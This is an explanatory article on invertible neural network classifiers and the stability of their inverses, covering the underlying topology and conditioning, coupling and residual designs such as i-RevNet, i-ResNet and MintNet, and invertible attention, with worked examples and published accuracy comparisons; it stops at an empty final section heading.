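# Invertibility and inverse stability of neural network classifiers

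## Invertible classifiers and stable inverses: the basic ideas

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes the answer in layers, normally losing most of the detail in the input. An invertible classifier keeps all of that detail until the last step, so a second computation, called the inverse, can recover the input exactly from the network's internal features. The inverse is stable when a small change in those features changes the recovered input only a little. Researchers worked out most of the theory between 2018 and 2021, largely on image classifiers.

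### Body and head

A classifier divides into two parts. The body turns the input into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. The head turns that vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision. (A function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities.)

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, which an ImageNet classifier reduces to 1,000 scores, one per class. The whole classifier therefore has no inverse, so "invertible" has to refer to only part of it. Song, Meng and Ermon (2019), in *MintNet*, call a classifier invertible when its body is invertible, whatever the head does. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, use the term the same way for an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards from any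 stage before the final projection onto the classes.

An invertible classifier discards no less information overall than an ordinary one, since it should still label photographs of two different dogs "dog", but it discards that information in the head. Suppose the head is linear, so that it multiplies a feature vector z of length 150,528 by a matrix W with 1,000 rows. Adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to z leaves every score unchanged, and such vectors form a space of at least 149,528 dimensions. We can describe that space completely using linear algebra, which is rarely possible when the loss is spread over dozens of nonlinear layers.

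### Why 1,000 scores cannot determine an image

A map is injective when different inputs give different outputs. It is surjective when every point of the output space is the output of some input, and bijective when it is both. A bijective map f has an inverse g, with g(f(x)) = x for every input x and f(g(y)) = y for every point y of the output space. An injective map that is not surjective has only a left inverse, which satisfies the first equation but not the second. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that map to it, so a map is injective exactly when no preimage contains more than one point.

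Preimages depend on which stage of the classifier is inverted. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three sets of inputs: those that share all the activations of a given layer, those that share all the class scores, and those that share only the winning class. Each set contains the one before. The last set has to be large in any useful classifier, because it includes every input that the classifier assigns to that class.

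A standard classifier that maps 150,528 numbers to 1,000 must send some different inputs to the same output. This follows because its layers are continuous, and Brouwer proved in 1909 that no continuous injective map exists from a space of higher dimension to one of lower dimension. Counting the numbers is not enough to prove it without continuity. *Metaphors in systolic geometry* (Guth, 2010) recounts Cantor's discovery in the 1870s that spaces of different dimension contain equally many points. Two real numbers can be packed into one by interleaving their decimal digits, but this packing is not continuous, since the output can jump when the input barely changes.

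The proof is short given a companion theorem of Brouwer's, invariance of domain. By that theorem, a continuous injective map from m-dimensional space into itself has an open image, meaning that every point of the image has a small m-dimensional ball around it that also lies in the image. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (Kihara, 2020) gives the remaining steps. If f were a continuous injective map from m dimensions into n, with m larger than n, we could pad each output with zeros until it had m coordinates. The padded map would still be continuous and injective, so its image would be open. But every point of that image ends in zeros, so the image lies in a flat slice that contains no m-dimensional ball, and therefore no such f can exist.

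In a quantitative version, which Guth calls the large fiber lemma, any continuous map from the unit cube to a space of lower dimension sends some two points at least 1 apart to the same output. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the possible images form a unit cube of 150,528 dimensions, so every continuous classifier with 1,000 scores gives identical scores to some pair of images at least 1 apart. A distance of 1 is small in this cube, whose diagonal is about 388 long. Shifting every value by 0.0026 is enough to produce it, and that is less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The lemma therefore doesn't establish whether a real classifier also confuses images that look different to people, which has to be tested by experiment.

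If the body is continuous and bijective with a continuous inverse, Brouwer's theorem applies in both directions, so the feature vector must have exactly as many numbers as the input. An injective body's feature vector may have more. For example, the map that sends x to (x, 0) is injective, and its left inverse drops the zero. With these extra dimensions, however, most feature vectors correspond to no input. If someone edits the features of an image, a left inverse still returns an input, but running that input through the body need not reproduce the edited features.

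Injectivity has to hold at every layer. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that a chain of injective layers is injective, but that if one layer maps two inputs to the same output, no later layer can separate them. The ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in these networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so it maps many different inputs to the same output.

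### How far an error travels

Consider the map that multiplies the first coordinate of a point by 10 and the second by 0.01:

f(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.01x₂).

The linear map that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.01 is bijective, and its inverse multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 100. If each output coordinate has an error of 0.001 before inversion, the recovered input is off by only 0.0001 in the first coordinate but by 0.1 in the second, so even an exact inverse can make errors a hundred times larger.

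The Jacobian of a map at a point is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Here it is the same everywhere, with 10 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a curved map, it varies from point to point. Local linearisation replaces such a map near one input with the linear map given by the Jacobian at that input. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions, in this case 10 and 0.01. The inverse has the reciprocal singular values, 0.1 and 100.

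The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 1,000. It limits how much a relative error can grow during inversion. For example, the input (1, 0) has output (10, 0). An error of 0.001 in the second output coordinate is one ten-thousandth of the output's length, but it moves the recovered input by 0.1, a tenth of the input's length. The relative error therefore grows by a factor of 1,000.

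A Lipschitz constant makes a claim about all pairs of points at once. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, use the standard definition: a map F is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where the double bars denote length. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works. For a differentiable map it equals the largest singular value that the Jacobian takes anywhere. The example has Lipschitz constant 10 and its inverse has 100. A map is bi-Lipschitz when both constants are finite.

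Scaling all outputs by the same factor changes the Lipschitz constant of the inverse but not the condition number. Multiplying the example's outputs by 100 gives singular values of 1,000 and 1. The condition number is still 1,000, but the Lipschitz constant of the inverse is now 1, so the inverse no longer enlarges any error. The condition number matters when errors grow with the features, and the Lipschitz constant matters when errors have a fixed size.

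The determinant is a poor guide to both the condition number and how much the inverse enlarges errors. Its absolute value is the product of the singular values, which is the factor by which the map changes volume. In the example, this is 0.1. Multiplying both coordinates by about 0.316 gives the same determinant, but the condition number is 1 and the inverse enlarges errors only about threefold.

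### Existence, computation and stability

Whether an inverse exists, whether a computer can evaluate it and whether it is stable are separate questions, and a positive answer to one does not settle the others.

An invertible function can have an unstable inverse. The function x³ is invertible because every real number has exactly one real cube root, but the slope of the cube root grows without bound near zero, so the inverse has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, if the true output is 0, an error of one billionth in the output moves the recovered input by one thousandth.

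Whether an inverse exists also depends on the region considered. By the inverse function theorem, a continuously differentiable map whose Jacobian has a nonzero determinant at a point is invertible near that point. A determinant that is nonzero everywhere does not guarantee a global inverse, although Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) claim that it does in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*. For example, the map from (a, b) to (eᵃ cos b, eᵃ sin b) has the determinant e²ᵃ, which is never zero, yet adding 2π to b gives the same output. Their definition of local invertibility is sound and does not rely on derivatives. It considers all pairs of points in a closed, bounded region that have equal outputs, and the map is invertible on the region exactly when the largest distance between such points is zero.

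An inverse can be computed without a formula for it. The equation y = x + 0.5 sin x has no elementary solution for x, but the slope of its right-hand side stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so an inverse exists and has Lipschitz constant 2. We can evaluate it by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − 0.5 sin x. Each round at least halves the error, so twenty rounds cut it by a factor of at least a million.

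An inverse can be computed accurately without being stable, though the two properties are easily confused. For i-RevNet, Jacobsen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation images forward through the network's body and back, and found an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the limit of machine precision. Yet they also describe the local inversion as ill-conditioned, meaning that its condition number is very large.

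The diagonal example shows how both can be true. A computer in single precision rounds each number by at most about one part in ten million. The input (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.01), with an error of roughly a billionth in the second coordinate. Multiplying by 100 brings that error back to about one ten-millionth, so the recovered input looks exact. But an outside change of 0.001 to the same coordinate is a million times larger than the rounding error, and it moves the recovered input by 0.1. A low reconstruction error on unaltered features is therefore evidence that the computer can evaluate the inverse there, but not that the inverse is stable.

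A network that is invertible in exact arithmetic may fail to be invertible on a computer if its inverse is unstable. Behrmann and colleagues (2020) bound the reconstruction error by the Lipschitz constant of the inverse times the rounding error of the forward pass, plus the rounding error of the inverse pass. They call an inverse "exploding" when the singular values of its Jacobian can grow without limit.

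### The mirror image of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's output changes a great deal. An unstable inverse is the same phenomenon with input and output exchanged, so a large change to the input has almost no effect on the output. In the diagonal map, moving the first input coordinate by 0.001 or the second by 1 shifts the output by 0.01. The ratio of these two input changes, 1,000, is the map's condition number.

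For a bi-Lipschitz body F with constant L, whose inverse has constant M, one line holds both sides:

(1/M)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand inequality limits how much the features can change when the input changes slightly, and the left-hand one guarantees that a large input change alters the features by at least some minimum amount. If M is huge, that minimum is close to zero, so the left-hand inequality rules out very little.

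Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish two degrees of such insensitivity. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays exactly the same, and robust to it if the output moves by no more than some small amount. An invariant network has no inverse, because the preimage of an output contains more than one point. A network that is robust to large changes may have an inverse, but an unstable one. An invertible body rules out exact invariance before the head, but not the near-invariance that an unstable inverse implies.

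A classifier should ignore lighting, position and background, so insensitivity is not in itself a fault. To identify when it is, Jacobsen and colleagues use an oracle, such as a human judge, in their work on excessive invariance. A familiar adversarial example changes the classifier's decision but not the judge's, whereas an invariance-based one changes the judge's decision but leaves the classifier's activations the same. They constructed images that look like quite different photographs but receive exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This is a far more serious collision than the barely visible one that topology guarantees.

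Reducing one kind of failure can worsen the other. Cui and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between adversarial robustness and excessive invariance, which the diagonal map illustrates crudely. Dividing all its outputs by 10 lowers the forward Lipschitz constant from 10 to 1 but raises the inverse Lipschitz constant from 100 to 1,000. This rescaling does not change the classifier's decisions if the head's weights are rescaled to match, so the constants are meaningful only relative to the head.

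### Uses of an invertible body

The main attraction of an invertible classifier is that inputs can be reconstructed from their features. One can change a feature vector and see the input it now corresponds to, instead of guessing from the numbers. Song and colleagues call invertible classifiers "arguably more interpretable" because a prediction can be traced back through the features. "Arguably" is a fair qualification, since an exact reconstruction shows what the features contain, which may be much more than the classification head uses.

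Invertibility also saves memory in training. The usual training method, backpropagation, works backwards through the network using the intermediate results of every layer, which the computer normally has to store. If the layers are invertible, the computer can instead recompute each layer's input from its output.

Engineers also use invertible networks for inverse problems, in which the task is to recover a hidden cause from a measurement, and for computing likelihoods. A normalising flow is an invertible network trained to turn data into a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. The likelihood of an input x then follows from the density π of the simple distribution and the Jacobian J of the network:

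log p(x) = log π(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Drawing a point from the simple distribution and running the network backwards gives a new sample that resembles the data. The determinant corrects the density for changes in volume. For example, the diagonal map squeezes a unit square into a strip of area 0.1, so the density at an input is a tenth of the density at the corresponding output.

These uses do not all need the same stability. Behrmann and colleagues (2020) observe that saving memory requires a working inverse only on the training data, while a normalising flow needs one on test data too and, for many purposes, on inputs unlike any in the training set. Editing features to explain a decision requires an inverse that works on feature vectors that may not come from any input in the data.

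## Building a classifier that can be inverted

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Either step can lose information. Using square, invertible matrices and strictly increasing activation functions would prevent this, but most invertible classifiers use a more flexible design. Each layer contains an ordinary subnetwork that has no inverse, and inverting the layer only requires evaluating this subnetwork again.

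### Coupling blocks

A coupling block splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It passes x₁ on unchanged and uses it to alter x₂. The additive version shifts x₂ by an amount t(x₁):

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁).

The output still contains x₁, so the inverse can compute the same shift and subtract it:

x₁ = y₁,  x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁).

For example, if t squares its argument, the forward pass maps (2, 3) to (2, 3 + 4) = (2, 7). The inverse squares the 2 and subtracts the result from 7, which returns 3. Squaring is not invertible, since 2 and −2 have the same square, but the inverse doesn't require a square root. In a classifier, t is a subnetwork of several layers, and the forward pass stays invertible however much information t loses.

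The affine version scales x₂ as well as shifting it. With elementwise multiplication, Song and colleagues write it as

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s is a second subnetwork. The inverse is

x₁ = y₁,  x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)).

The exponential is never zero, so the inverse can always undo the scaling. If the scale factor in the example is 2, the output is (2, 10), and the inverse computes (10 − 4)/2 = 3.

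Additive and affine blocks differ in their effect on volume. Both have a triangular Jacobian (all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero), so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. In an additive block these entries are all one, so the block preserves volume exactly. An affine block can expand or compress space, which helps a normalising flow fit its data but also affects the stability of the inverse. NICE, an early normalising flow from 2014, uses additive blocks, and its successor Real NVP uses affine ones. A classifier does not need to compute likelihoods, so additive blocks are usually enough.

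One block leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next block has to swap the roles of the two halves. Suppose a second block adds the second coordinate to the first, turning (2, 7) into (9, 7). The inverse undoes the blocks in reverse order: 9 − 7 = 2, then 7 − 4 = 3. Jacobsen and colleagues note that Feistel ciphers in cryptography and the lifting scheme, a method for computing wavelet transforms, have a similar structure.

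The main weakness of coupling is that the mathematics doesn't determine which numbers should go into which part of the split. Song and colleagues report that performance is sensitive to this choice.

### From RevNet to i-RevNet

The ResNet, a standard image classifier since 2015, consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input. In 2017 Gomez and colleagues rebuilt it from additive coupling blocks and called the result RevNet. They wanted to save memory during training by recomputing features instead of storing them.

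RevNet is not invertible as a whole. Like other image classifiers, it shrinks the image grid at several points, which keeps training time reasonable and makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. Max-pooling does this by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and a strided convolution does it by applying a small filter only at every second position or so. Both normally lose information, which rules out running the whole body backwards. The network still saves nearly as much memory, because the computer can store the inputs of these few stages and recompute everything else.

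i-RevNet replaces these stages with a reshuffling of pixels into channels. A channel is one grid of numbers, and a colour photograph has three. The reshuffling takes each square of two by two pixels in a channel and turns it into a single pixel in four channels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels becomes a grid of 112 by 112 with twelve, and both contain 150,528 numbers. After five such steps the grid is 7 by 7 with 3,072 channels, still 150,528 numbers. Moving numbers around loses nothing and introduces no rounding error. A filter that covers a few neighbouring positions on the small grid now draws on a large part of the original image, as it would after pooling.

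Between these steps, i-RevNet uses additive coupling. If the current features consist of two halves a and b, a block turns them into

(b, a + F(b)),

which includes the swap. From an output (p, q), the inverse recovers b = p and a = q − F(p). F consists of three convolutions, each following a ReLU, and the middle one has only a quarter as many channels as the others. On its own, F would therefore discard a great deal.

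The head averages each channel over the 49 grid positions, applies a ReLU and multiplies by a matrix to obtain the 1,000 class scores. The averaging alone reduces 150,528 dimensions to 3,072, a loss of about 98%.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet in 2018. The measure below is top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | Inverse of the body | Top-1 error | Parameters |
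|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | None | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | None for the whole body | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | Left inverse | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | Full inverse | 26.7% | 29 million |

The injective version matches the ResNet's error but has about seven times as many parameters. Before its first block, it doubles the number of channels by adding ones filled with zeros, so every later layer has about 300,000 numbers. Wider layers tend to classify better, but each filter then takes more channels as input, which accounts for the extra parameters.

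The bijective version adds no zeros. It has about as many parameters as the RevNet, spread over 300 layers instead of 56, and its error is 1.5 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the gap to its narrow early layers. These layers cannot be widened freely, as they can in an ordinary classifier, because a bijective body must keep exactly 150,528 numbers throughout. Jacobsen and colleagues did not search widely for better settings, which may explain part of the gap. The error on the training images fell at almost the same rate as the ResNet's, which suggests that invertibility did not make the data harder to fit. Training took about a third longer than for a plain RevNet because the bijective version has more channels.

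On this evidence, an invertible ImageNet classifier in 2018 either was two percentage points less accurate than a ResNet or needed several times as many parameters.

### Invertible residual blocks

Coupling changes only half of the features at a time. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, avoid the split by keeping the ordinary ResNet block,

y = x + g(x),

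and restricting the correction g. Some restriction is necessary, since the correction g(x) = −x sends every input to zero. They show that the block is invertible if the Lipschitz constant L of g is below 1. They call the resulting network an i-ResNet.

Two different inputs cannot then have the same output. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most Ld, which is less than d, so their outputs are at least (1 − L)d apart. The same inequality limits how unstable the inverse can be.

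This argument does not establish that every y has an input, or how to find it. Both follow from Banach's fixed-point theorem. Fix an output y and rewrite the equation as x = y − g(x). A solution is a fixed point of the map T(x) = y − g(x), that is, a point that T sends to itself. For any two points a and b,

‖T(a) − T(b)‖ = ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖,

so T always brings points closer together. It can have no more than one fixed point, because it would have to leave two of them in place and also bring them closer. To find one, start anywhere and apply T repeatedly. Each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so the step lengths shrink at least as fast as a geometric series and the points converge. T leaves their limit in place, so the limit is the input we want. This works for every y, and the block is therefore bijective.

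The theorem also limits the error after n rounds. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the starting point and x⁽ⁿ⁾ the result of round n,

‖x − x⁽ⁿ⁾‖ ≤ Lⁿ/(1 − L) · ‖x⁽¹⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾‖.

In the earlier equation y = x + 0.5 sin x, the function g(x) = 0.5 sin x has Lipschitz constant 0.5. For y = 2, starting from x = 2, the first four rounds give 1.5454, 1.5002, 1.5012 and 1.5012, so the iteration settles near x = 1.501. The formula guarantees only that the error after four rounds is below 0.06, but the actual error is about one millionth. The bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope of g, 0.5, while the slope near the solution is only about 0.035.

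The first round subtracts the correction computed at the output, 0.5 sin 2, and gives 1.545, which is easy to mistake for the answer. But the correction has to be computed at the unknown input, and it takes the remaining rounds to find it.

A Lipschitz constant below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for a block to be invertible. The block y = x + 3x has a correction with constant 3, but its inverse is x = y/4. The iteration x ← y − 3x diverges on this block because each round triples the error. So an unrestricted network may still have an inverse even if the iteration fails on it.

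### Keeping the correction small

To keep L below 1, Behrmann and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer of g separately. Their g consists of three convolutions with activation functions between them. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the individual constants. A convolution is a linear map, so its constant is its largest singular value. The ReLU, tanh and the ELU (a smoother relative of the ReLU) each have a constant of 1. L is therefore below 1 if the largest singular value of every convolution is below 1.

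Swish and GELU, two smooth activation functions common in newer networks, have Lipschitz constants of about 1.1 and 1.13 (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Because these constants exceed 1, a contractive block can use either function only after rescaling.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on the convolutions. It estimates the largest singular value of a convolution W by power iteration, which repeatedly applies W and then its transpose to a vector. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the amount of stretching gives an estimate σ. The method multiplies W by c/σ only if σ exceeds a chosen limit c, with c below 1.

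Power iteration gives a lower bound on the true value, so a convolution can exceed the limit slightly during training. After training, Behrmann and colleagues computed the singular values by a more exact method and found them all below 1. The limits multiply across layers, so the three convolutions together have a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.73 with c = 0.9 and 0.13 with c = 0.5. Spectral normalisation also slows training. A forward and backward pass over 128 images took 0.5 seconds with it and 0.2 seconds without it.

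### What the limit costs in accuracy

The i-ResNet experiments used three sets of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the classification error in per cent for each value of c. The "no limit" column gives the error for the same architecture without spectral normalisation, and ResNet-164 is a conventional network of similar depth and width.

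| | ResNet-164 | No limit | c = 0.9 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.50 | 6.69 | 6.78 | 6.86 | 6.93 | 7.72 | 8.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.30 | 23.97 | 24.58 | 24.99 | 25.99 | 27.30 | 29.45 |
| Guaranteed inverse | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A loose limit of c = 0.9 raises the error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.09 points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. A strict limit raises the error more, especially on the harder task, CIFAR-100, where c = 0.5 adds more than five points.

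The "no limit" column isolates the effect of spectral normalisation, but its network already has the other changes that invertibility requires, such as reshuffling in place of strided convolutions. Compared with ResNet-164, this unrestricted network is 1.19 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 points better on CIFAR-100. Most of the gap between a conventional ResNet and the best i-ResNet on CIFAR-10 is therefore not due to the Lipschitz limit.

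Behrmann and colleagues published reconstructed images and a separate graph of reconstruction error against the number of rounds for different values of c. With c = 0.9, the CIFAR-10 reconstructions look identical to the originals. This test used 100 rounds per block, so that a poor result could not be due to stopping too early. In practice, errors were invisible after 5 to 20 rounds, which took as much computation as 5 to 20 forward passes, or 0.15 to 0.75 seconds for 100 images. Lowering c by 0.2 roughly halved the number of rounds needed for full convergence.

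Without the limit, the same procedure failed on CIFAR-10 but recovered MNIST digits almost exactly. A trained network can therefore be invertible by this method without being designed to be, and Behrmann and colleagues found it hard to predict when this happens.

The accuracy figures also depend on padding. Before the first block, the i-ResNet adds 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels, because its blocks cannot increase the dimension of the features. Removing the padding lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about two percentage points. With padding, the body receives 16,384 numbers, of which only 3,072 come from the image. The body is bijective on the padded space but only injective on images, so edited features may not correspond to any image.

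Behrmann and colleagues also compared their design with coupling by turning Glow, a normalising flow from 2018, into a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its error was 12.63% with affine blocks and learned channel mixing, and 12.36% with additive blocks and fixed channel reordering. An i-ResNet with similar numbers of layers and channels reached 8.03%. They concluded that residual blocks are better suited to classification than Glow's blocks.

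That conclusion does not extend to all coupling blocks. In the same study, an i-RevNet with settings comparable to those of ResNet-164 had an error of 5.6%, lower than that of any i-ResNet. Glow's poor result may be due more to its other components or to its training, which diverged unless the learning rate was much smaller.

*Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) is a later attempt to make each block more expressive under the same limit. When every layer is limited, small reductions accumulate until a long chain of layers hardly responds to its input. To counter this, each layer in the correction g passes on its input alongside the transformed version. Joining two functions with constants K₁ and K₂ gives a function with constant at most √(K₁² + K₂²). Two parts with constant 1 therefore give at most √2, and dividing by √2 restores the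 limit.

They also apply their activation function to both x and −x, so that where one copy is nearly flat, the other usually is not. As a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, the network scored 3.25 bits per dimension, against 3.28 for an improved i-ResNet with slightly more parameters. Lower is better on this measure of likelihood, so this is a small improvement. They report an advantage, too, when one network both classifies images and models their distribution.

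### Triangular layers and MintNet

An i-ResNet is awkward to use as a normalising flow because there is no fast, exact formula for the determinant of its Jacobian. Behrmann and colleagues approximate the logarithm of the determinant with the first few terms of an infinite series, and using five terms made the computation about four times slower. MintNet, by Song and colleagues, allows the determinant to be computed exactly without splitting the input into two halves.

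Its layers are triangular. After the numbers in the input have been put in a fixed order, each output number depends only on the input number in the same place and on earlier ones. For example:

y₁ = x₁³ + x₁,  y₂ = x₂³ + x₂ + 5x₁.

The layer maps (1, 2) to (2, 15). To invert it, we solve x₁³ + x₁ = 2, which gives x₁ = 1. We then subtract 5 from 15 and solve x₂³ + x₂ = 10, which gives x₂ = 2. Each equation has one unknown and an increasing left-hand side, so its solution is unique. Unlike a coupling block, the layer transforms both coordinates.

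Song and colleagues prove more generally that a map is injective if its Jacobian is continuous, triangular everywhere and has a nonzero determinant everywhere. The claim is false without the triangular shape, as the example with eᵃ cos b and eᵃ sin b showed. When a triangular Jacobian has a nonzero determinant, none of its diagonal entries can be zero, so by continuity none can change sign. Each output therefore always rises or always falls with its own input, and we can solve for the inputs one at a time.

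To build such layers for images, MintNet masks its convolutions, setting some filter weights to zero. An output value can draw on any earlier channel within the filter's reach. In its own channel it can draw only on itself, on the rows above and on pixels to its left. A full layer adds three masked convolutions to a positive multiple of the input:

f(x) = t · x + W₃h(W₂h(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Here t contains only positive numbers, h is an increasing activation function, W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the masked convolutions, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants. The network flips the signs of certain weights in W₂ so that raising an input never lowers its own output through the convolutions. The slope is then at least t, so every equation has exactly one solution. MintNet alternates layers whose outputs depend on earlier pixels in the order with layers whose outputs depend on later ones, since otherwise the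 outputs for the first pixels could never depend on the last pixels.

Solving for one number at a time would take 3,072 steps per layer on a CIFAR-10 image. MintNet instead updates all the numbers at once:

x ← x − α(f(x) − z)/D(x),

where z is the known output, D(x) contains the diagonal entries of the Jacobian and α is a step size. The method converges for step sizes between 0 and 2 if it starts close enough to the answer. This guarantee is weaker than the i-ResNet's, which holds from any starting point. In the experiments, 120 rounds were enough. When the networks generated 64 CIFAR-10 images by running backwards, this took 118 seconds, compared with 2,890 seconds for the sequential method and 99 seconds for an i-ResNet.

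MintNet reached 99.6% accuracy on MNIST, the same as a ResNet of similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 it reached 91.2%, compared with 92.6% for the ResNet. Both networks classified every training image correctly, so the invertible network had enough capacity to fit the data but generalised slightly less well.

### The obstacle in transformers

Many newer image classifiers are transformers, which represent an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a vision transformer, each token starts as a small patch of the image. The central operation, self-attention, applies linear maps to the tokens and then computes a weighted average of all of them for each position. The weights come from a softmax of the dot products between tokens, so tokens with a large dot product influence each other most. The network adds the result to the original token, so each block has the residual form x + g(x).

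The i-ResNet recipe can't be applied directly to ordinary dot-product attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that such attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose each token is a single number and the weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is zero, all N tokens receive equal weight, and the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, which has no upper bound.

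For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, that slope is 67. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8, because the weights shift sharply towards the 10. For the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the slope is nearly 6,700. Since the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

If the tokens have limited size, a finite constant exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Luo and colleagues collect several upper bounds on this constant. One, from 2024, grows with the square of the largest permitted input size and the square root of the number of tokens. For 197 tokens, inputs of length at most 10 and weight matrices with norm 1, it is about 4,900. To guarantee an inverse from this bound, a designer would have to divide the attention output by nearly 5,000, which would leave it with almost no effect. The true constant could be lower.

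Kim and colleagues change the attention instead. They apply the same linear map to both tokens in a pair, and tokens that are closer after the map receive more weight. The resulting attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. Their bound on this constant grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens when changes in the input and output are measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Dividing the attention output by this bound makes the correction contractive and the block invertible.

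The experiments measured the effect of this restriction on character-level text prediction, not on classification. With a fixed learning rate, the best ordinary transformer had eight layers and a test loss of 1.017. Eight invertible layers had a loss of 1.079, and sixteen had a loss of 1.029, about the same as four ordinary layers (1.032). Distance-based attention without the division had a best loss of 1.008, so the reduced capacity comes mainly from dividing by a conservative bound. One practical benefit of the restriction was that the invertible version trained with eighteen layers at this learning rate, while ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten.

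In a further test, fixed-point iteration failed to invert ordinary attention blocks on inputs chosen to resemble the difficult case in the proof. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that such blocks are not invertible in practice. But the test shows only that the iteration fails, and it also fails for y = x + 3x, which is invertible.

Coupling avoids the obstacle, since it places no limit on the subnetwork that computes the shift. A reversible transformer keeps two streams of tokens and computes

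y₁ = x₁ + A(x₂),  y₂ = x₂ + M(y₁),

where A is ordinary dot-product attention and M is the feed-forward subnetwork that follows it in a standard transformer. The inverse first finds x₂ = y₂ − M(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − A(x₂). As in RevNet, the blocks save training memory whether or not the rest of the network is invertible.

For a vision transformer to be a fully invertible classifier, the step that turns patches into tokens must also preserve all the information in them. A 16-by-16-pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers, so if patches do not overlap, each token needs at least 768 entries. If both streams start as copies of the same tokens, the body is injective but not bijective.

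### Choosing between the designs

The accuracy figures in the table below come from different datasets and training procedures, so each can be compared only with its own baseline. They date from 2018 to 2021, and the image classifiers in the table are convolutional networks far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The figures therefore do not establish how much accuracy a current classifier would lose if it were made invertible.

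| Design | Type of inverse | Cost of inverting | Training memory | Accuracy against baseline | What the design forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevNet | Exact formula for each block, none for the whole body | About one forward pass through the blocks | Stores only the inputs of non-invertible stages | ImageNet error 25.2%, ResNet 24.7% | Changing both halves of the features at once within a block |
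| i-RevNet | Exact formula for the whole body | About one forward pass | No need to store intermediate features | ImageNet error 26.7% (bijective) or 24.7% (injective, 181 million parameters), ResNet 24.7% | Pooling, strided convolutions and, if bijective, any change in the number of features |
| i-ResNet | Fixed-point iteration from any starting point | 5 to 20 forward passes for visually exact images | Can recompute features, but needs the iteration at each block | CIFAR-10 error 6.78% at c = 0.9, 6.69% without the limit | Corrections with a Lipschitz constant of 1 or more |
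| MintNet | Iteration that converges from a nearby starting point | Up to 120 rounds per layer | Can recompute features, but needs the iteration at each layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy 91.2%, ResNet 92.6% | Filters that look both ways in the pixel order within one layer |
| Distance-based attention | Fixed-point iteration from any starting point | Several evaluations per block | Can recompute features, but needs the iteration at each block | Text loss 1.029 with 16 layers, ordinary transformer 1.017 with 8 | Dot-product attention and separate maps for the two tokens in a pair |
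| Reversible transformer | Exact formula for each block | About one forward pass through the blocks | No need to store features inside the blocks | Depends on the model | Updating both token streams at once |

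## Testing whether an ordinary trained classifier can be inverted

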